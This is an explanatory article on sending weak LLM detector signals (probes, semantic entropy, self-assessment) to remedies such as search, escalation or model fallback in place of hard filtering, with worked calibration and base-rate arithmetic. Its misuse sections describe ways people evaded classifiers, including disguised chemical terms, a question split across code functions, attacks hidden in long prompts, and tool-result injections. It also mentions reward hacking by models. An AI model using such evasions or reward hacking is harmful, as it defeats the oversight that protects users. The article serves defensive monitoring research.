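# Sending weak internal detector signals to remedies instead of blocking outputs

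## What it means to route a detector's signal

Large language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, and they sometimes help people who mean harm, so developers run detectors alongside them. A detector is anything that scores how likely a request, claim or answer is to be false, harmful or outside what the operator allows. Detectors miss some bad items and flag some good ones, so it matters what the system does after a high score. Routing the signal means sending the doubtful item to something that can help with it, such as a search engine, a second check or a different model, instead of deleting or refusing it immediately.

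Suppose a model writing a biography produces a birth year, and a detector gives that year a 40% chance of being false. The simplest system is a hard filter, which deletes whatever scores above a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.3 deletes the year, even though it is correct in six out of ten such cases. If the cut-off is 0.5, the year stays, and the reader gets a false one in four out of ten such cases. No cut-off handles this year well, because the filter can only delete it or keep it.

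Instead of deleting the year, the system can apply a remedy. It can search for the year, then keep or replace it depending on what it finds. It can abstain, which in a biography might mean leaving the year out and telling the reader so. It can ask the model to correct the sentence, or it can resample, having the model write the passage several more times to see whether the same year comes back. It can escalate by passing the sentence to a slower and more accurate checker, which may be a model or a person. Or it can fall back to a different model to write the passage. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the general shift from attaching a score to a finished answer to using a control signal that triggers an action while the model is still working.

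### The terms, on one birth year

While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Activations encode the model's internal state, but people can't understand them in raw form (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score.

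Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes for this kind of text, with biographies of famous people among their prompts. For each token, their simplest probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the token's list of activations at one layer, w is an equally long list of weights, b is an offset, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. A name or date often spans several tokens, and its score is the highest of their scores, since the error may be in only one token. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong.

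When an item's score crosses a threshold, the detector flags it and the system acts. Suppose a batch of biographies contains 1,000 names and dates, of which 100 are false. The base rate, the share of all items that are bad, is 10%. Obeso and colleagues' best probes caught about 70% of the false entities in long answers (the recall) at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the true ones (the false positive rate). A threshold and the two rates it produces are called an operating point. On this batch, the probe would correctly flag 70 false items and wrongly flag 90 true ones. Precision, the share of flagged items that are bad, would be 70 out of 160, or 44%.

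Precision moves with the base rate even when the detector stays the same:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If only 10 of the 1,000 details are false, the same operating point gives 7 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, and precision falls to about 7%. To estimate how many flags are correct, an operator needs to know roughly how common the bad items are, as well as the detector's recall and false positive rate.

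The 40% on the birth year is also only meaningful if the probe is calibrated, so that about 40 in 100 of the dates scoring near 0.40 turn out to be false. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) required its probes to be calibrated. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that its probes were imperfectly calibrated, so it selected uncertain cases by closeness to the median score instead of closeness to 0.5. A badly calibrated probe may still rank false dates above true ones, which is enough for a hard filter. Choosing among remedies also requires calibration, because whether a search is worth running depends on the actual chance that the year is wrong.

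### Where the score comes from, and why it is cheap

A detector is internal when it works from the model's own computation. Probes do this most directly. A detector can also use token probabilities. At every step the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, and a wide spread, or a low probability for the token it chose, can indicate doubt. A third source is the model's own assessment. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses and gets back a compact verdict on the safety of the conversation.

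These signals take little extra computation. The monitored model generates its activations anyway, so the only addition is the probe itself, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. McKenzie and colleagues put the saving over separate language-model monitors at six orders of magnitude. Self-assessment takes a little more computation than a probe. The conversation is still in the cache, a store of intermediate results that spares the model from processing the text again, so the model only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens. Checking facts against outside sources takes far more, because a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which takes several searches and model calls to verify, as Obeso and colleagues point out.

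Semantic entropy, which measures how far several sampled answers differ in meaning, is one exception because it takes several generations to compute. A detector that takes little compute to run can also be expensive to build. Obeso and colleagues needed a frontier model with web search to label their training text, and Kramár and colleagues found that training on long inputs raised their costs more than tenfold.

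Internal detectors can also pick up reasoning that a model doesn't write out, which a monitor that reads only text misses. This advantage has grown recently. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The score can also come early. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) proposes reading a probe before the first token of the answer, in time to start a search. Obeso and colleagues' scores arrive token by token, and self-assessment arrives once the response is complete. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses "earliness" to mean whether a signal triggers while recovery is still possible. If the reader already has the biography, a search can at best lead to a correction afterward.

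### What each remedy costs and repairs

| Remedy | What it costs | What it can repair | When the flag was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A query and the time to read the results | A false fact, if a findable source has the right one | Usually a short delay; a bad source can displace a correct fact |
| Abstain | The content of the answer | Nothing, though it keeps a false statement from the reader | The reader loses a correct answer |
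| Correct | A short extra generation | An error that the model can recognise on a second look | The model keeps the claim, or swaps a true one for a false one |
| Resample | One or more further answers | An error that varies from sample to sample | The new answer may be worse than the old |
| Escalate | A call to a larger model, or a person's time | A mistaken flag; the answer itself still needs fixing | Delay, and then the answer goes through |
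| Fall back | A second answer from another model | Mostly the risk of giving strong help to a dangerous request | A legitimate user gets a weaker answer |
| Hard filter, for comparison | Almost nothing to run | Nothing | The reader loses correct content |

Abstention is the remedy closest to a hard filter. The main difference is that the reader learns that something is missing.

Wrong flags do some damage under every remedy in the table. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured that damage in *From Uncertainty to Action* for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. They took 1,864 recorded runs and intervened at every step before the last with each of four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect, a critic's feedback, an action from a stronger model, and guidance based on past failures. They then ran the roughly 82,000 resulting continuations to the end. On AppWorld, a set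 of coding tasks in simulated apps where a run scores 1 or 0, all four kinds of help lowered the score when given at a random step of a run that had succeeded without help. The average loss reached 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other.

In the same experiment, the signals that best identified failing runs differed from those that best identified the step where help would work. P(True), the probability that a model assigns to its own output being right, was among the weakest detectors of failure but the most consistent guide to where an intervention helped. This makes it hard to judge a detector without naming the remedy it will trigger.

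A detector can cast doubt on the birth year, but a better year has to come from a document, a fresh sample or a model that knows more. *Detection Without Correction* reports that trying to fix wrong answers by steering, which means adjusting the model's activations during generation, failed in all seven models.

Both rejection and staged checking are much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, let a machine decline to read badly printed characters and sought the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), worked out how errors and rejections trade off under the best possible rule. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, define a model with this option as one that returns either its prediction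 or a special symbol for "no answer", after which a human expert can take over. Later work on learning to defer also considers how good that expert is, and the best policy then no longer hands over every case where the model is most uncertain. A famous early example of a cascade, a chain in which a fast detector decides which inputs reach a slower one, is the face detector that Viola and Jones (2001) describe in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*. It chained 38 classifiers, each of which processed only the image patches that the previous one had let through. A first stage with just two features, at about 60 processor instructions per patch, could keep every face in a validation set while letting through 40% of the patches without one. That false positive rate would be far too high for a final decision, but it was useful in a first stage because it cut the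 remaining work by more than half.

### Doubtful facts and suspicious requests

The birth year triggers an uncertainty signal, a sign that the model may lack the information to support its claim. Other signals indicate possible misuse, such as a person seeking help with a cyberattack, or misbehaviour by the model. The probes and threshold arithmetic can be identical in all these cases, but the remedies differ, mainly because each case takes different information to resolve.

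Evidence settles a doubtful fact, such as a year, and the user and the operator both want the right answer. The system can try to find it through search, correction or resampling. Prasad and colleagues' system, for example, asks the model to maintain, retract or correct a flagged claim. Sometimes the doubt lies in the question, as when two people share the name in the request, and then it helps to ask the user which one they mean. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* separates this kind of clarification from deferral because the system keeps control of the task and asks only for the information it lacks.

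Misuse may involve no error to correct. A working exploit is a correct answer, and a remedy that improves its accuracy makes things worse. Whether a request is misuse often depends on the person's purpose, which is hard to tell from the text. Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed the misuse probes that Google runs on Gemini, studied cyberattacks partly because harmful prompts there closely resemble common requests from defenders. Attackers also adapt to fool probes, which someone looking up a birth year has no reason to do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes people who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", or who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a codebase.

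Base rates also differ. On the factual benchmark SimpleQA, Obeso and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of questions and got fewer than 30% of those right, so a flag there has a good chance of being correct. Misuse appears to be far rarer. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, although a flag rate is only a rough guide to a base rate. When bad requests are that rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flags fall on innocent users. McKenzie and colleagues' probe had 43% recall at a 1% false positive rate. They judged it too weak to act on users directly, but thought it could be useful where a flag only triggers further analysis.

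Misuse signals therefore tend to lead to escalation or fallback. In Cunningham and colleagues' design, a first-stage flag sends the exchange to a more accurate classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because it doesn't refuse anything itself. The self-assessments of Zhang, Xia and colleagues include a priority score for human review. According to an OpenAI help page, some cybersecurity and biology requests to GPT-5.6 go through an additional automated check, after which the response either continues or stays hidden, so a user flagged by mistake may lose only time. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes fallback. When a cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 5 is flagged, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is notified. Anthropic keeps a hard filter for one category, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

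When a detector flags misbehaviour, the model is under suspicion, and the user may have done nothing wrong. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), for example, presents probes for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. Asking the same model to correct itself means relying on the model that is in doubt, so it is safer to send the signal to a separate checker or a person. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) concerns uncertainty, but its definition of escalation suits this case because the system may not continue on its own until it has clarification, confirmation or additional input.

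## How accurate internal detectors are

A remedy can help only if the flags that trigger it are right reasonably often. Reported accuracy for internal detectors ranges from nearly perfect to no better than chance, sometimes for the same method. Much of that variation comes from differences in the data researchers use to train and test the detectors.

### How to build a probe

A developer first collects a model's answers to many prompts and labels them as good or bad. The label can apply to a name, a sentence or a whole answer. The developer then runs the labelled text through the model and records the activations at one or more layers. Each token now has a list of numbers and a label, and predicting the label from the numbers is an ordinary classification problem.

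The usual classifier is logistic regression, the formula σ(w·h + b) used to score the birth year. Training adjusts w and b to minimise a total penalty. Each bad item with score p adds −log p to the penalty and each good item adds −log(1 − p), so a confident mistake adds much more than a hesitant one. Since h can have thousands of entries, developers usually also penalise large weights to keep the probe from fitting noise.

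More elaborate classifiers may not work better. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tried twelve alternatives to this kind of logistic regression on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none beat it. Much of the signal lay along one direction, the difference between the average activations for hallucinated and factual text. A probe did no better than chance once that direction was removed. The best layer varied by model, so they evaluated a probe at every layer by cross-validation (fitting it on part of the training data and testing it on the rest) and averaged the scores from the best five.

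A text produces one score per token, and the developer has to pool these into a single score. An average suits text that is bad throughout, while a maximum suits a single wrong date. An attention probe computes a weighted average:

score = Σ exp(q·h)(v·h) / Σ exp(q·h)

The sums run over the tokens. The vector q sets how much each token counts, v sets what it contributes, and training fits both.

Obeso and colleagues changed how they pooled token scores during training. At first they counted every token of a false entity as bad, which gave the probe many examples. Later they counted only the entity's highest-scoring token, as they do when the probe is in use.

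### Doubt about words and doubt about facts

Token entropy measures the spread of the next-token probabilities as −Σ p log p and needs no labels. But it mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. A model that always names the right capital may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, regardless of wording. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to judge whether the answers entailed each other. They grouped answers that did so in both directions, then computed entropy over the groups. If six of ten samples give a birth year of 1931, three give 1932 and one gives 1913, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln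 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten answers match, it is 0.

The standard measure for comparing such detectors is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, ordinary entropy 0.691, and a supervised probe 0.687. The probe did worse when its training data came from a different dataset.

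Semantic entropy misses errors that the model makes consistently. If the training data contained the wrong birth year, all ten samples may give that year, and the entropy is then zero. The grouping can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, although either would have answered the question.

Sampling five to ten answers also multiplies the computation needed for each question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) needed 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, moved the sampling to the training stage. They computed semantic entropy for a set of training questions, labelled each one high or low, and fitted a logistic regression to the activations. This didn't require knowing the right answers. In use, the probe needs activations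 from only one answer, or from the question alone before the model answers. These probes transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, but they were less accurate than full sampling. Like full sampling, they probably miss consistent errors, since a question that the model consistently gets wrong is labelled "low" in training.

### Fabricated names and dates in long answers

Obeso and colleagues tested probes on text where a remedy would have to act on single facts. They started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed answers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones on specialist topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for the entities in each answer and labelled each entity as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated.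 The five models tested were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B.

The detectors were compared on Llama-3.3-70B. A LoRA probe adds small trainable adjustments to the model's weights, which can change what the model writes, whereas a linear probe doesn't change the model.

| Detector | Long answers: AUROC | Long answers: recall at 10% false positives | Trivia answers: AUROC | Trivia answers: recall at 10% false positives |
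|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 95% |

The probes had their largest advantage on long answers. On short answers the entropy baselines were more competitive, and for the smaller Llama model token entropy (0.94) beat the linear probe (0.92). An operator who only handles short factual questions could reasonably try token entropy first, since it is computed from probabilities the model already produces while answering.

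These figures measure agreement with Claude's labels, which contain errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. In another check, the team planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling process caught 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities. At a base rate of 10%, those rates would produce 81 correct hallucination labels and 142 wrong ones for every 1,000 entities. The real labels were probably more accurate than that, because the team used prompts that provoke many hallucinations. Even so, a probe can raise its measured accuracy by reproducing the labeller's mistakes.

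The method also has trouble with false relations between real things, such as crediting a real scientist with a real prize that someone else won. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) reports a related gap in probes that check text against a source passage. The probes' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.99 for made-up details in news summaries and 0.75 for stories whose last sentence contradicted an earlier one.

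### What happens on unfamiliar data

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined why detectors score well on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models wrote from supplied material. The dataset covers three tasks with very different error rates. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the answers that turned structured data into prose, 52% of the question-answering cases and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-prose answer without examining its content reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for the leading detector. Such a detector may largely be recognising the task. The data-to-prose prompts are easy to recognise because they contain JSON, a structured data format, and a simple probe identified them perfectly.

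They then trained a logistic-regression probe on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset. Its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and the other detectors also scored close to chance. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) ran a similar test, training on two datasets and testing on a third. Neither its new probe nor a linear probe transferred reliably.

Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes did much better on unfamiliar text, with an AUROC of 0.91 on medical questions and 0.88 on mathematics problems that were absent from training. The most likely reason is that their training data was broader. Linear probes trained only on short answers were about 0.10 behind on long answers, while those trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind on short ones. The failures of narrowly trained probes therefore mean that a score on the training benchmark is weak evidence of how well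 a probe will work on other traffic, but they don't show that all probes fail on new data.

Some benchmarks also make detection artificially easy because the model reads a prewritten false answer instead of producing its own. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that a probe's AUROC on HaluEval, a popular benchmark of this type, fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote the answers itself. Lee and colleagues' average of 0.952 also comes from prewritten answers, and they limit their claims to that setting. *PARALLAX* also concludes that every method is near chance on RAGTruth, but this is less well supported. The paper's own results include one method at 0.78, and *SIRIN* (2026) reports 0.88 for its best probe on the question-answering part.

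### Whether the probe uses the evidence

Many systems retrieve documents and have the model answer from them. A probe for such a system should give a high score to an answer that the documents don't support. To check whether probes do this, Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, computed the internal features three times: from the answer alone, from the question and answer, and from the question, documents and answer.

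On a set of questions about long financial documents, the full version of the detector had an area under the precision-recall curve (precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 0.97. The answer alone supplied 80.6% of the signal above the baseline. On another test set, whose false answers Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote, the answer alone did nearly as well as the full version. Shuffling the labels and replacing the answers with meaningless codes ruled out a simple leak in the test setup, so the signal was in the wording of the answers.

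That signal can still be useful. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) blocked the flow of information from the question to the answer inside twelve models. This sharply changed some of the probe's predictions but barely affected others. The unaffected predictions were more common for obscure subjects, about which the models had learned less. They persisted even when the model was given only the answer, so the answer evidently carries some information about whether it is true.

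A probe can't show whether the answer matches a particular document. Suppose a search finds a page that gives the birth year as 1932 and the model still writes 1931. A probe that mostly responds to the answer's wording may score both years the same. An operator who wants to use a probe after a search should score the same answers with and without the retrieved text. If the scores hardly change, the system needs a checker that compares the answer with the text.

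### Short attacks in very long prompts

Misuse probes can miss a harmful request that takes up a tiny part of the input. Kramár and colleagues hid such requests before, after or between whole repositories of code. A linear probe that averages its token scores missed 99% of these long attacks, compared with 14% of short ones.

Averaging explains most of this. Say an attack takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, each attack token scores 10, and every other token scores −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 the harmless code would score alone. An attention probe can give the attack more weight, but hundreds of thousands of small weights on other tokens still add up. The basic version missed 88% of the long attacks.

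Taking a maximum avoids the dilution but raises the chance of a false flag with each harmless token. One linear probe that used the highest value of a running average missed only 2% of the long attacks, but it flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short inputs. It still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

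### How a good ranking can produce bad flags

AUROC summarises the ranking over every possible threshold, while a deployed detector uses only one or two. If every attack scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts but lower than the remaining 6%, the AUROC is 0.94, yet a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches no attacks.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four internal detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals. One detector on Llama-2 had an AUROC of 0.94 for one family. It caught 11% of that family at a measured false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. With the false positive limit set at 1%, no detector averaged more than 42% recall across the families, even though average AUROC reached 0.96.

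In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) reports a worse result for an agent exposed to malicious instructions in its tool results. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 bad cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Gao had required 40 bad cases for a firm conclusion, so the result is more a warning than a reliable estimate.

A detector tested on equal numbers of good and bad items will also have lower precision in use if bad items are rarer there, but its AUROC will stay the same. With the simulated scores in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), for example, a threshold that flags 10% of good items has a precision of about 85% if half the items are bad and 6% if 1% are. The area under the precision-recall curve changes with the share of bad items (the base rate), but its chance level equals the base rate, as *The Calls are Coming from Inside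 the Model* (2026) explains. A value of 0.30 would therefore be strong at a base rate of 1% and weak at 25%.

A threshold set on curated prompts may also produce more false positives on real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set a linear probe's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged 12% to 26%, depending on the model and the source of the prompts. Resetting the threshold using real prompts lowered the false positive rate to about 5% or below, but it also lowered average recall from 77–95% to 40–71%.

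Finally, errors accumulate when one answer contains many items. If a probe wrongly flags 10% of true entities and its errors are independent, a completely accurate biography with 20 names and dates has an 88% chance of at least one false flag. This may be acceptable if the system acts on each item separately, but not if it withholds the whole biography after any flag.

### How to check calibration

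To check calibration, an operator sorts labelled items into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its items that are bad. If a bin holds 200 dates with an average score of 0.40 and 90 of them are false, the gap is 5 percentage points. A reliability diagram plots the average score against the share of bad items for each bin. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of items in each.

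Ranking and calibration are separate properties. Halving every score from a well-calibrated detector would make it poorly calibrated without changing its AUROC, which measures only ranking. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, built probes from the attention patterns of three models and tested them on mathematics problems. Across the three models, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.95, while expected calibration error stayed between 0.04 and 0.06.

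Good calibration on a test set also doesn't guarantee good calibration at another base rate. Suppose half the dates in a test set are false, including 40% of those that score 0.40. If only 10% of dates are false in use, and false and true dates each keep the same spread of scores, the odds that a date scoring 0.40 is false fall by a factor of nine, from 0.40/0.60 to about 0.074, which is a probability of about 7%. An operator who knows both base rates can make this correction directly. Otherwise, the operator needs to recalibrate the scores on fresh labelled traffic.

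### What to measure before choosing a remedy

The labelled sample should come from the system's own traffic and include items the detector did not flag, because checking only flagged items measures precision but not how many bad items the detector missed. Where bad items are rare, the operator can add known bad examples to estimate recall, but should leave them out when estimating the base rate. Labelling the sample by a different method from the training data also helps. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that when both use the same labelling convention, a good test result can't show whether the probe tracks the evidence or just the convention.

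The sample also has to be large enough for the target false positive rate. Suppose the operator scores m good items and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The actual false positive rate exceeds a target α only if all m items missed the top α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Keeping that risk below 5% takes at least 59 items for a target of 5%, as Gao calculates, and 299 for a target of 1%. The items must be independent, so ten answers to the same question count as fewer than ten items.

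Evaluations should report recall and false positives separately for each type of error or attack and for short and long inputs, because an average can hide a group that the detector misses almost entirely. They should also measure both on the unit the remedy acts on, such as a single date for a correction or a whole answer for a fallback to another model.

For resampling, the operator should also check how many of the flagged errors change from one sample to the next. If the plan is to search before answering, the operator should judge accuracy by the score taken at the end of the question, even if a score taken after the answer is more accurate.

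## What blocking on a weak signal costs

An operator who knows a detector's recall, its false positive rate and the base rate of false claims can calculate how many true and false claims a hard filter would delete. In the earlier batch of 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, deleting everything that the probe from Obeso and colleagues flags removes more true claims (90) than false ones (70). The share of false claims drops from 10% to 3.6%, because 30 of the remaining 840 claims are false.

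On these numbers, deletion is still worthwhile if a false claim does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as losing a true one (90 divided by 70), and in a patient leaflet it may well do far more. But if only 10 of the 1,000 claims are false, the filter deletes 99 true claims to remove 7 false ones, so a false claim would have to do more than about 14 times as much harm to justify deletion. With this probe, the filter deletes more true claims than false ones whenever fewer than one claim in eight is false. A reasonable filter for an error-prone model can therefore become a bad one when the operator switches to a more accurate model, even if the detector works equally well on both.

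### How false flags add up

Some filters withhold the whole answer after a single flag. If an answer contains 50 claims, all of them correct, and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − f)^50

where f is the false positive rate per claim. At the probe's rate of 10%, the chance is 99.5%, so almost no correct answer of this length gets through. At 1% it is still about 39%. Keeping it below 5% would take a rate of about 0.1% per claim, a hundred times stricter than the probe's operating point, and the probe would then catch far fewer false claims.

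In practice, a detector's errors are probably not independent, since an unfamiliar topic can trigger many false flags at once. The false flags are then concentrated in fewer answers, but their overall rate doesn't change. With a 10% false-positive rate, a filter that deletes flagged claims one by one still removes a tenth of the correct text on average.

Short answers avoid most of this compounding, but blocking hallucinations still means losing some correct answers. Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer short factual questions and replaced the answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold. They concluded that reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they considered impractical.

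The chance of a false flag also grows with the number of steps in an automated task. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that a protein-design pipeline may chain structure prediction, backbone generation, sequence design and a simulation, and that a refusal at any step ends the run. If a pipeline calls a model 20 times and each call has a 1% chance of a mistaken refusal, about 18% of legitimate runs fail.

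### A deleted claim and a needless search

When a filter deletes a correct birth year from a biography, the reader can't tell it was ever there. Neither can the operator, unless someone logs the deletions and checks a sample of them. If the system searches for the year instead, a false alarm usually adds a query and a few seconds, and the year stays.

Searching before deleting saves most of the flagged true claims, even when the search is imperfect. Suppose a search correctly judges nine in ten flagged claims, and the system deletes only the claims that the search rejects. The system keeps 81 of the 90 true claims that the probe flagged and deletes 63 of the 70 false ones. The finished text has 891 true claims and 37 false ones, an error rate of 4.0% compared with 3.6% for the hard filter. For nearly the same accuracy, the reader loses 9 true claims instead of 90. If the search also finds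 the right facts, the system can replace up to 63 false claims, which a filter can't do.

Checking only the flagged claims takes 160 searches, while checking every claim would take 1,000. The advantage over deleting the flagged claims depends on how accurate the search is. A search that was right only half the time would remove 45 true claims and leave 35 of the flagged false ones. An operator who cared mostly about accuracy might then prefer to delete all the flagged claims.

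Deletion can also damage the text that is left. In a mathematical argument, removing one step may leave later steps unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

### How much text a guarantee removes

Conformal factuality is a more careful form of deletion. The operator chooses how often the remaining text must be entirely correct, and the method finds a threshold that achieves that rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method for language models.

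A language model first splits each answer into separate claims. A scoring method then rates how likely each claim is to be true, so here a low score is the bad sign. For every answer in a labelled calibration set, the operator records the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Any threshold above that value would leave only true claims in that answer. The operator sorts the n recorded values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

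⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where α is the failure rate the operator will tolerate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In use, the filter deletes every claim that doesn't score above the threshold.

The guarantee comes from a ranking argument. If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its value is equally likely to fall at any of the n + 1 positions in the ranking. With probability at least 1 − α, it falls at or below the threshold, and the filter removes every false claim from the new answer. This holds regardless of the quality of the scores, but if the signal is weak and false claims often score higher than true ones, the threshold rises and the filter deletes more text.

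Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelled the claims by hand. They scored each claim by how often it reappeared in five fresh answers. On biographies, filtering raised the share of entirely correct answers from about 25% to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. A paragraph on the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore shrank to his dates, his activism and the region he came from. The filter removed fewer claims where GPT-4 made fewer mistakes. Raising the share of entirely correct answers by 15 percentage points meant removing about a quarter of the claims on questions from Google searches and about a tenth on mathematics problems.

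In later tests, filters with stricter guarantees removed much more. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied a 90% guarantee to GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. The filter kept 24% of the claims with Mohri and Hashimoto's score, and 39% with a learned combination of four scores. An answer about how often people need the shingles vaccine lost almost all its claims. As an alternative, they let the guarantee vary so that most answers kept at least 70% of their claims, and told the user the resulting probability. The shingles answer then kept nearly all its claims, with a stated 63% chance of containing no errors.

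*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports the losses at five levels for GPT-6 Luna, which could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. In each cell, the first figure is the average share of claims kept, and the second is the share of answers with at least one claim left.

| Guaranteed level | HotpotQA (questions that need several sources) | Natural Questions (Google searches) | TriviaQA (trivia) |
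|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% / 98% | 63% / 79% | 98% / 98% |
| 85% | 74% / 88% | 47% / 63% | 83% / 85% |
| 90% | 62% / 80% | 36% / 51% | 70% / 74% |
| 92.5% | 49% / 67% | 24% / 36% | 58% / 65% |
| 95% | 24% / 36% | 11% / 17% | 43% / 51% |

Filtering to the 80% level loses little on HotpotQA and TriviaQA because over 80% of the unfiltered answers there already had no unsupported claims, compared with 65% on Natural Questions. At the 95% level on Natural Questions, the filter deleted roughly three supported claims for every unsupported one.

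The choice of score and the small calibration sets probably made the losses worse. The score measured only how closely a claim resembled the retrieved passages, which is a weak sign of truth. Each calibration set had just 30 answers, so the 95% threshold was the highest of 30 scores. A single high-scoring unsupported claim could therefore set the threshold for every answer, and the level actually enforced was closer to 97%. The accuracy figures are less certain than the figures for how much text was removed, because the experiment used only 60 questions per dataset and GPT-6 Luna judged the support for its own claims.

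An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct, and the guarantee can make the answers people receive look much better than they are. In Rehman and Yeh's *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini met a 95% target on Natural Questions, with 96% of its filtered answers passing. Only 10% of the filtered answers contained any claims, and just 72% of those were fully supported.

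Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore recommend reporting how many answers are non-empty and how accurate those are. To test what happens when false claims become more common after calibration, they also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and accuracy fell below the guaranteed level. Adding enough of these false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but many more answers came out empty.

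A filter can also make a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) cites evidence that this can work better in long answers.

### Who loses the most

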